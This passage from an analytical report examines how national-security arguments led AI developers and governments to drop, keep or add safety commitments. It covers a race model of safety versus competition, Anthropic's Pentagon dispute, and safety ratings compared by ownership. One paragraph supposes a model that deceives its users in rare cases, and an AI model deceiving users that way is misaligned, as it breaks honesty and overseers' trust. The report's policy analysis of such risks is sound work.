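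British critics disagree about how to make the access last. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expects the US government to keep treating its lead in AI as a security asset, and thinks Britain shouldn't plan to rely on AISI for more than two years. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make independent testing compulsory. In the Lords debate, a member asked for AISI to be able to delay or prevent dangerous launches in the UK. Such a law would stop developers who preferred not to share a model from selling it untested in Britain, but it couldn't make the US government grant an export licence. If the US refused one, Britain might have to choose between losing the model and using it untested.

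## National security as a reason to drop, keep or add commitments

When the White House asked for American tests before British ones, its stated aim was to secure American systems first, which makes sense if AI development is a race between states. Executives also describe their industry as a race when they explain why they can't stop for more testing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this argument into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*, which can be used to calculate how many safety precautions a leading team can take and still win when a rival is close behind.

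### A race between two teams

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

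A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team dislikes a rival winning. The team doesn't mind who wins if enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader's capability is higher by Δ, its capability lead. The follower can win only if its safety level is more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses *s*, the follower's safest winning attempt therefore succeeds with a probability just under *s* − Δ, and that is also what the attempt is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*. It prefers to hold back when

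*s* × (1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*.

A leader that chose more safety than this would lose the race, so its safety level is

safety = lead ÷ enmity, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5 and the lead stays the same, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The leader can't go above 0.6 in this case without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. If the leader chose 0.7, for example, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which would be worth more to it than the 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 it would get by letting the leader win. If enmity falls to 0.3, the leader can take every precaution.

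Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, and enmity set to 1, the average chance of disaster is about 67% when the teams know all the capabilities and 50% when they know none, not even their own. Later work qualifies this result. In *Information Hazards in AI Races*, teams compete less if they learn they are far apart, but may cut corners to win if they learn they are close. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to hold back together. The secrecy that usually comes with national security could therefore reduce or increase the danger.

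The model leaves out several complications that Armstrong and colleagues mention: teams may be unsure of each other's capabilities and safety levels, may dislike some rivals more than others, and may adjust their choices as the race goes on. It also has a single prize, no regulator and no customers who would pay more for a safe product. Real developers release new AI models every few months, and some precautions, such as protecting an AI model from theft, help a company stay ahead. The formula is useful for seeing whether a change raises or lowers safety, but nobody can measure a real company's enmity and calculate its safety level.

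Some experimental evidence supports the claim about the follower. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. They were playing a game and had no lawyers or public to answer to, so the result is better evidence of the incentive than of how companies handle it.

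### Rival states and shared owners

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that joint projects and trust between nations could reduce enmity. Their formula can also be applied to foreign ownership and rivalry between states, though they didn't do this and the figures here are only illustrative.

Rivalry between states plausibly raises enmity. An engineer might be disappointed if another company in the same city built the first powerful AI, but horrified if a hostile government controlled it. In the two-team case, however, only the follower's enmity matters, because the follower decides whether to take more risk to overtake the leader. If an American company leads, its Chinese rival's fear of an American success limits how cautious the company can be, and the company's own opinion of China matters only if it falls behind.

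A government that tries to hold back a foreign rival could therefore reduce safety at home. Suppose that new export controls widen the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also convince the Chinese follower that an American victory would be intolerable, which raises its enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.5. If enmity had stayed at 0.5, safety would have risen to 0.8. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that a state that races makes its opponent more likely to race. It makes this point against advocates of racing, who see a prisoner's dilemma in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does.

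Shared owners should have the opposite effect, since an investor with stakes in both teams gains something whichever wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same race model to study profit sharing between rivals, which works similarly. The effect of a shared owner depends on how much weight managers give the rival's profits, which is the fraction *w* in O'Brien and Salop's formula for common ownership. Managers who care only about profit value a rival's success at *w*, so enmity is 1 − *w*. If *w* is 0.5, enmity is 0.5, and a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.6. But in the earlier example of a fund with 1% of a founder-controlled company, *w* was about 0.002, so enmity is 0.998 and safety stays at 0.30.

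The overlapping Gulf stakes in American developers are therefore probably too small to make the race noticeably safer. MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority hold these stakes in competing American companies, so they also don't connect American developers with Chinese ones, the rivalry that worries governments most. A fund with large holdings in both a leading American developer and a leading Chinese one might reduce enmity between them, but it is hard to imagine either government allowing the fund much influence.

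### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google cited rivalry between countries in February 2025 when it withdrew promises it had made in 2018. Fortune (2025) reports that the company deleted its promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. EFF, a digital rights group, reports that Google also deleted promises not to pursue technologies likely to cause overall harm or technologies whose purpose violates widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

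The company's spokesperson referred reporters to a blog post by Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, which didn't mention the deleted promises. Hassabis and Manyika wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and, as quoted in a second article by Fortune (2025), described a "global competition" for AI leadership. Readers had to infer that this competition was the reason for the change. The reference to democracies suggests competition with China more than with OpenAI or Microsoft.

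This is a weak reason for dropping all four promises. Wanting democracies to have better weapons than their enemies is a reason to drop the promise on weapons. It is much less clear why democracies would need Google to drop its promise on human rights, especially as Hassabis and Manyika named respect for human rights as one of the values that should guide AI. Senator Markey complained in a letter to Google, published by his office, that the nearest replacement was a vague commitment to "pursue AI responsibly".

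Google also had a commercial reason to drop its old promises, because a company that refuses military work can't win military contracts. Fourteen months after dropping them, it agreed to the classified use of Gemini that its London staff opposed. This doesn't prove that Google planned such a deal in 2025, but the contract would have been very hard to reconcile with the old promises.

Google DeepMind's international leadership didn't prevent the change. Hassabis, a Briton who had secured a limit on military use as a condition of selling DeepMind, co-wrote the post that explained it. The word "democracies" is broad enough that a British executive could support American military work without putting one country's interests above another's, which may have made the new wording easier for an international company to accept.

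### Anthropic's pause pledge

A year after Google's change, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection. In a statement to Business Insider, cited by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. It worried that other developers, most of them American, could continue while it paused, and its announcement doesn't mention China.

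One of the three reasons Anthropic gave in the announcement was that its tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but these tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also gave a political reason, saying that policymakers now prioritized competitiveness and growth and that safety had gained little support at the federal level.

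The third reason was that Anthropic couldn't meet the highest requirements alone. It quoted a RAND report that said protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. A company that promises to pause until it has this protection might therefore need a government's help to resume.

Only part of this explanation fits the race model. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay depends on having a significant lead, which matches the formula, where a smaller lead leaves less room for safety. The ambiguous biological tests don't fit, because they would have been a problem even without a competitor. Rivalry between states probably mattered indirectly, since American politicians give the fear of losing to China as one reason for not regulating AI. This is an inference about the political climate, and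 Anthropic didn't make the argument in its announcement.

What could restore a commitment depends partly on whether the company's rivals are American or foreign. If Anthropic can't pause because OpenAI and Google won't, an American law that applied to all three could remove most of the problem. If the obstacle is a Chinese developer, the same law would solve less of the problem and might even be used as an argument against the pause. When a company gives up a promise because of "competition" without saying which competitors it means, it is harder to know what would have to change for it to restore the promise.

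### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic kept another commitment under considerable pressure. Its contract with the US Defense Department, worth up to $200 million, barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and wouldn't let a private supplier decide which operations it could carry out.

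The Pentagon's concern was reasonable, because a military commander needs to know that a system will work during an operation, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how a country defends itself. But the government could have chosen another supplier. Instead, on 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Governments had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries. It required military contractors to cut ties with Anthropic, which threatened far more business than the original contract.

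The designation rested on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

| Law | Court and date | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code | District court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked the designation | The government had punished Anthropic for its speech, and this law requires a bad motive on the company's part |
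| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 | The judges upheld the designation by 2 to 1 | The finding of a risk only had to be reasonable, whatever Anthropic's motive |

Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing critics. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she noted that days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. She also found that Anthropic had no secret access to models already running in national security systems.

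The appeals court didn't dispute that Anthropic meant well, but it focused on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court pointed to an agency whose researchers had asked Claude questions that it wouldn't answer, and to Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would break its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the reported refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

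This reasoning could apply to other developers, since they all train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. If the ability to build in a refusal is enough to make a supplier a risk, officials can choose which suppliers to exclude, and they will presumably choose those whose restrictions get in their way. A developer that commits to training its model to refuse something could then face the same charge as one that actually plans sabotage.

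On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but not out of the rest of the government.

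The two sides also disagree about how broad the limits are. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's first day of trading, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. If he is right, the restrictions go well beyond the two uses Anthropic emphasises. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reproduces his remarks, also cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in operations against Iran even after the talks had collapsed. That makes it harder to believe that the Pentagon considered the model dangerously unreliable.

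None of the reported grounds for either ruling concerned Anthropic's foreign shareholders, but its foreign business may have helped it hold out. The whole $200 million contract was worth less than a day's sales at the revenue rate Anthropic reached in October, and a company with customers in many countries can more easily withstand losing one government as a customer. That protection is limited, because the order against foreign access stopped foreign sales of two models in an evening.

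Anthropic's limit on surveillance covers only mass surveillance of Americans. The company makes no comparable promise to customers in Germany or India, although it earns money in both countries. Foreign regulators can't easily fill the gap, because the EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Contracts for any lawful purpose

Other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the Pentagon reached agreements with eight leading AI companies in May 2026 to use their systems on classified networks. Google and OpenAI allow any lawful purpose, reportedly except domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight. On paper, they therefore share much of Anthropic's concern, as did many of the employees who signed the March letter.

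The important difference is who decides whether a use is forbidden. Without a veto, the companies depend on the government's view of what counts as "appropriate". A presidential memorandum of 5 June told the Defense Secretary to update the department's main directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and to review it every year. A contract that refers to appropriate human control may therefore permit more next year than it does now, even if its wording stays the same. By contrast, Anthropic's prohibition on fully autonomous weapons changes only if Anthropic agrees.

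The same memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also makes it harder for companies to impose such limits. National security agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no "commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts in which the contractor or a subcontractor has repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, such as for testing or urgent operations, but must report each exception to two senior White House advisers within 30 days.

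The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic or mention usage policies. But Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, say the termination rule is largely considered a response to the dispute, and the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads it as aimed at companies that want to limit government use. A company could perhaps still prohibit some uses if it couldn't enforce the prohibition. A right to suspend service when a customer violates the prohibition would be a way to prevent use, which the memorandum tells agencies not to allow.

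The rule on changes could also affect ordinary safety work. Suppose a developer discovers that a model deceives its users in rare circumstances. It can immediately correct the version it sells to the public, but it would need the government's approval to make a material change to the military version. Officials have good reason not to want a system to change during an operation. They would have to judge quickly whether the flaw was more dangerous than the update, though the developer would probably understand the flaw better.

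The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and keeps commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses these assurances as lip service. The assurances do add a duty, but the government enforces it against itself. Under Anthropic's terms, someone outside the government could also object.

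### Commitments added for security reasons

Security worries have also led companies and governments to add protections. The clearest example is securing model weights, which Anthropic said it couldn't fully achieve alone. The June memorandum gave agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with companies that want help. Agencies can share threat intelligence, join a company in attacking its own systems to find weaknesses, strengthen data centre security and support research that private companies can't do alone. This is one of the few measures that directly addresses one of Anthropic's reasons for weakening its policy, although it came more than three months after the policy changed.

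Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed the executive order inviting developers to let the government test their models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects classified systems, decides which models are covered, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The NSA also administers the classified tests. Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

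Concern about rivals, which had justified the tests, also led the White House to shorten them. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over fears that the original order would harm American competitiveness. The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30. A month is probably enough to try many known attacks, but it leaves little time for the slower studies that Anthropic found it needed for biological risks.

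Ward & Berry's *Harden It or Ship It?* argues that the order and the memorandum also give companies competing instructions in practice. Under the order, a developer should hold back a model while officials test it, but under the memorandum, agencies should get the most advanced models "without delay". Giving testers early access could satisfy both if the tests went well. If they went badly, an official who wanted the model fixed and an official who wanted it in use could each cite a presidential instruction.

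The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September deals more with how companies govern themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

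An outside auditor is still a useful addition, because auditors can check a company's claims about any danger, including dangers that involve no foreigners. The accord could matter most at companies with weaker internal checks than OpenAI or Anthropic. Companies from six countries signed the Seoul commitments, but the accord's six signatories are all American, so it gives an American company no assurance that its Chinese rivals are also being careful.

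*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies a race model to the accord. It divides the pressure to race into three parts: how heavily companies discount the future, the danger their work creates for others, and the contest for the prize. An auditor might reduce the contest by confirming that a competitor had slowed down. That would not make a company less impatient or reduce the harm it causes to people who aren't its customers. An audit of internal controls also doesn't require anyone to slow down.

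### How a security framing could raise standards

A company can defend itself better against a foreign intelligence service with a government's help, and a theft can undo its other precautions. In the race model, if a theft cuts a lead of 0.3 to 0.1 and enmity is 0.5, the level of safety the leader can maintain falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Even someone who cares only about accidents therefore has reason to want strong security, because a developer that expects to keep its lead has more time for testing.

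Security arguments also succeed politically where safety arguments fail. In February 2026 Anthropic complained that safety had little traction in Washington. By June, an administration that generally opposed AI regulation had set up tests for frontier models, mainly because of what they could do in cyberattacks. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) mentions the models' ability to find unknown software vulnerabilities and carry out complex operations with little human help. A general argument about the public interest would probably not have persuaded the same officials as quickly.

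These gains are real but fragile. The June tests are voluntary and focus on cyberattacks, so a company could pass them with a model that was dangerous in some other way. The government can drop the tests as quickly as it introduced them. If officials convince foreign rivals that the United States wants to dominate them, those rivals will become more hostile, which may cancel out the benefit of a larger lead. That is a reason against presenting every safety measure as a way of beating China, though not against protecting weights, which threatens nobody.

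### How it could narrow the meaning of safety

An official who sees foreign misuse as the main danger may think that excluding foreigners, as the June order against foreign access did, solves the problem. The official would then give less attention to an accident inside an American laboratory, or to a model that its developer can't control.

The June memorandum is partial evidence against this criticism. It requires systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. It also orders research and standard tests for these qualities. Military commanders have at least as much reason as safety researchers to fear a weapon that fails to follow instructions, so military demand could lead to funding for work on keeping AI systems under human control.

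But the memorandum gives that control to the government and treats a developer's power to restrict its own model as a threat. A system that reliably carried out every lawful order would meet the standard, even if its developer had promised the public that it wouldn't carry out some of them. Safety includes both control by the user and limits set by the developer, and a strict security framing encourages the first while weakening the second.

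*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing promotes secrecy and so hinders public debate about the risks. When the NSA classifies its tests, an outside researcher can't point out that they omit an important danger, and a foreign regulator can't rely on the results.

Security arguments can also favour keeping limits. In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former national security officials supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing, arguing that its position strengthens America's global advantage in AI (Foretek (2026), *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). They accept the aim of staying ahead but dispute that forcing companies to drop their limits serves it.

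In a brief opposing the rehearing, a think tank aligned with Trump argued against Anthropic by citing the company's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026). If judges found that persuasive, a company could lose defence customers partly because it had published a frank risk report, and its lawyers would have another reason to publish less.

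## Comparing companies by home country and ownership

If foreign ownership strongly affected safety commitments, companies with different owners should by now have visibly different ones. Several groups score AI companies on safety, which allows a rough comparison. But some grade promises and others behaviour, and all depend heavily on what companies choose to publish.

### How the raters arrive at their scores

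The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including current harms and governance. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents, news reports and answers to a company survey up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, each deciding how to weight the indicators.

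The institute converts the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the experts' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains. Anthropic's domain grades run from D+ for existential safety (its plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities) to B+ for information sharing. Their average is (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55. The published score is 2.66, presumably because the institute averaged the experts' numbers before rounding them to letters.

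SaferAI, another nonprofit, scores only the text of safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which are based on risk management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Phrases such as "may consider" get lower marks than firm promises. A framework's total is the average of its scores in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Anthropic's total is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4, or about 34%.

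That was the highest score, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%. The scores don't measure whether a company keeps its promises or whether the tests it promises are any good. Stelling and colleagues note, for example, that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its tests, although its framework committed it to sharing the results.

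The two ratings overlap because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators in its safety frameworks domain, though its own experts assign the grades.

### Twelve companies from six countries

Few companies publish what percentage of their stock foreigners hold, so the ownership column describes what is known instead.

| Company | Home country | Foreign ownership | Published framework | Future of Life Institute, 2026 (out of 4.3) | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 |
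|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Minority stakes, including sovereign funds | Yes | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | United States | Large minority stake (SoftBank) and a sovereign fund | Yes | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | United States (run from London) | Parent is a listed American company | Yes | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | United States | Listed, under its American founder's control | Yes | 1.32 | 21% |
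| xAI | United States | Minority stakes, including sovereign funds | Yes | 0.65 | 16% |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | China | Listed in Hong Kong, foreign share unclear | No | 0.88 | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Parent listed in New York and Hong Kong | No | 0.87 | Not scored |
| DeepSeek | China | None known | No | 0.47 | Not scored |
| Mistral | France | Large minority stake (ASML) and American investors | No | 0.33 | Not scored |
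| Cohere | Canada | Minority stakes, including American investors | Yes | Not scored | 8% |
| Naver | South Korea | Listed in Seoul, with many foreign shareholders | Yes | Not scored | 10% |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Minority stake and board seat (Microsoft) | Yes | Not scored | 24% |

SaferAI's scores are older. They cover Anthropic's policy as it stood before the company dropped its pause promise in February 2026. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July.

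The five American companies average 1.78 on the Future of Life Institute's index, and the other four average 0.64. But the American companies differ from one another by up to 2.01 points, much more than the 1.14-point gap between the two averages. Three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and France. The institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global rather than regional problem.

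Only the five American companies have both scores. Neither rating covers both G42 and Mistral, or both Naver and DeepSeek, so much of the international comparison depends on which companies each rater included.

G42 ranked third among the twelve frameworks. It earned 90% for promising yearly outside audits, and it was the only company with a management committee dedicated to AI risk. Its rank would be the best evidence that a company outside the United States can match the large American developers if SaferAI had not helped write the framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role, and Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, says that SaferAI, which he founded, "co-wrote" the framework. A rater will presumably favor a document that reflects its own idea of good risk management. The other two companies from outside the United States, Naver and Cohere, average 9%, while the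 nine American companies average 21%.

### What companies did after promising the White House

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of what companies had done instead of grading the wording of their policies. Sixteen companies had made eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. The researchers divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions (76%). The whole team then settled the rest.

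OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, while Apple scored 13%. The average was 53%. Only two of the sixteen companies were based outside the United States. Cohere scored 43%, and Stability AI, a British company, scored 37%. Both are below average, but so are seven American companies, so the study provides very little evidence about the effect of nationality.

Scores differed more by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Its six members averaged 74% and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies that signed in the first round, in July 2023, averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in the second. The forum may help its members keep their promises, or companies that already had large safety teams may have been more likely to join.

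Even this study partly measures disclosure. A company that protects its model weights well but never describes how gets no credit. Eleven companies scored zero on the commitment to secure weights, and the average was 17%. (The study also gives 22.9% in one place, but the scores of individual companies fit the lower figure.) But companies that make no images or audio received full marks for watermarking.

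### Which Seoul signatories published a framework

The Seoul promise is easier to check because a company has either published a safety framework or it hasn't. METR lists the twelve signatories that had done so by December 2025.

| Home country | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
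| Canada | Cohere | |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| China | | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |
| France | | Mistral |

Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework for severe risks, compared with three of the nine others. IBM and Samsung are debatable cases. IBM published a summary of how it already governs AI, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR doesn't count either as a framework for severe risks.

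Several companies that eventually published frameworks did so late. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks such promises, found in February 2025 that most of the original sixteen companies had not met every part of the commitment, including Meta, Mistral and xAI. An earlier version of METR's list showed only a draft from xAI and nothing from Nvidia. MiniMax and 01.AI had little time to prepare. According to MLex (2025), the British government added them to the list of signatories on 7 February, only days before the Paris summit at which frameworks were due. But Nvidia joined on the same day and published a framework later that year.

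In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at Z.ai or Mistral. Mistral signed the EU Code, so it may have given the AI Office a framework that the public can't read. The AI Office could then check Mistral's promise, but customers and outside researchers could not.

Of the two Emirati signatories, G42, which has Microsoft as a shareholder, published a framework, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body, did not. Microsoft's stake may not explain the difference, because G42 also had international customers to reassure.

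### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

Only one Chinese company signed at Seoul itself, although the organisers had approached others. Seven months later, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer (2025) compares this pledge with the Seoul commitments in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* and finds some identical wording. Both ask companies to attack their own models to find severe threats, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to set up internal bodies responsible for safety.

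The Chinese text goes further than the Seoul text on data security and critical infrastructure, and it has a provision on open-source projects, where Chinese developers are especially strong. Unlike the Chinese text, the Seoul text focuses on red lines, its limits on severe risk. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive to a government that wants AI to strengthen the economy.

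The pledge may still be harder to ignore than a promise made at a foreign summit. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced it, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the work. Working groups from the same alliance made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that later formed the basis of binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the safety pledge also leads to binding rules, companies with no foreign owners would have a commitment that their own government had made hard to abandon.

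By June 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had still not published safety frameworks. But the Future of Life Institute credited Alibaba with disclosing its models' tendencies to misbehave, and Z.ai with having some arrangements for handling incidents and controlling models inside the company.

Outsiders have done some of the testing. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, launched the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in July 2026. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China (2026), reports that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. In September the newsletter covered the staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Staged release is a precaution, but a company that hasn't published a framework can skip it for the next model without breaking a commitment.

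### Does foreign ownership predict the scores?

Comparing the five American companies holds home country constant. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have taken money directly from foreign funds, while Google DeepMind and Meta have not. The first three average 1.86 on the Future of Life Institute's index, slightly higher than the 1.67 average of the other two. But this difference depends heavily on which companies are included. Without Anthropic, the average for companies with foreign funds falls to 1.47, below the other group's average. Without xAI, it rises to 2.47.

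Five companies are too few to give a convincing result. Even if the three with foreign funds had taken the top three places, this would happen by chance one time in ten, since there are ten ways to pick three companies out of five.

Other characteristics fit the scores at least as well. The three top companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also make many of the most capable models, so they have had more dangerous abilities to test for and more money for testing. Age fits even better, since the three companies with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all started in 2023 and the other six are older. A young company has had less time to hire a safety team and write policies. But with only nine companies, anyone who tries enough characteristics will find one that fits, so the match with age may be a coincidence too.

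Size explains less, since Meta and Alibaba are far larger than Anthropic but score lower. Home regulation explains little by itself, since the lowest-scoring company is from the European Union, which has the most demanding AI law. Regulation still affects some scores. The institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own initiative.

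Twelve companies are too few to separate these influences with a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. If one rater had scored all twelve, foreign ownership on its own would need a correlation with the scores of at least 0.58 to pass the usual test of significance (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). After allowing for size, age, capability and home regulation, the required correlation rises to about 0.71. To have an 80% chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.3, researchers would need about 85 companies, several times as many as exist at the frontier.

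### What the raters can see

The scores may also favour companies that publish a lot in English. Four of the five American companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, compared with one of the other four. Answering the survey is itself an indicator, and so is endorsing a 2025 statement the institute organised against building superintelligence. Another indicator is reporting to a G7 scheme, although, according to the index, the Chinese companies aren't based in G7 countries.

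The institute tried to correct for this. It gave its experts a summary of Chinese AI law, and one of the seven works in Beijing. They still had to decide how to interpret missing information. When they found nothing about whistleblowers at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some saw nothing to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation either. Chinese companies also submit some safety assessments to regulators without publishing them, so a foreign rater can't tell whether a company's assessment is weak or just confidential.

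The bias can also work against American companies. American courts and journalists have publicized many alleged harms from OpenAI's and Google's products, and the experts marked both companies down for them. Raters might never hear about similar harms in a country with a less free press.

Raters disagree even about companies that publish in English. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta one percentage point higher than Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Differences this large between rating methods could easily hide any effect of foreign ownership.

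### Foreign investments beside policy changes

Following one company over time avoids some of these problems, because its home country and most of its founders stay the same. METR's *Published company policies* gives dates for Anthropic's policy revisions. The table lists the clearest foreign investments beside changes in safety policy.

| Company | Foreign investment | Change in safety policy |
|---|---|---|
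| Anthropic | September 2025: Qatar Investment Authority, GIC and Ontario Teachers' | No new version until February 2026 |
| Anthropic | February 2026: MGX | February 2026: version 3.0 drops the unconditional promise and adds Risk Reports |
| Anthropic | May 2026: GIC, MGX and Temasek | May 2026: version 3.3 |
| OpenAI | October 2024: MGX and SoftBank | No new version until April 2025 |
| OpenAI | March 2025: SoftBank agrees to lead a $40 billion round | April 2025: a new version allows looser requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
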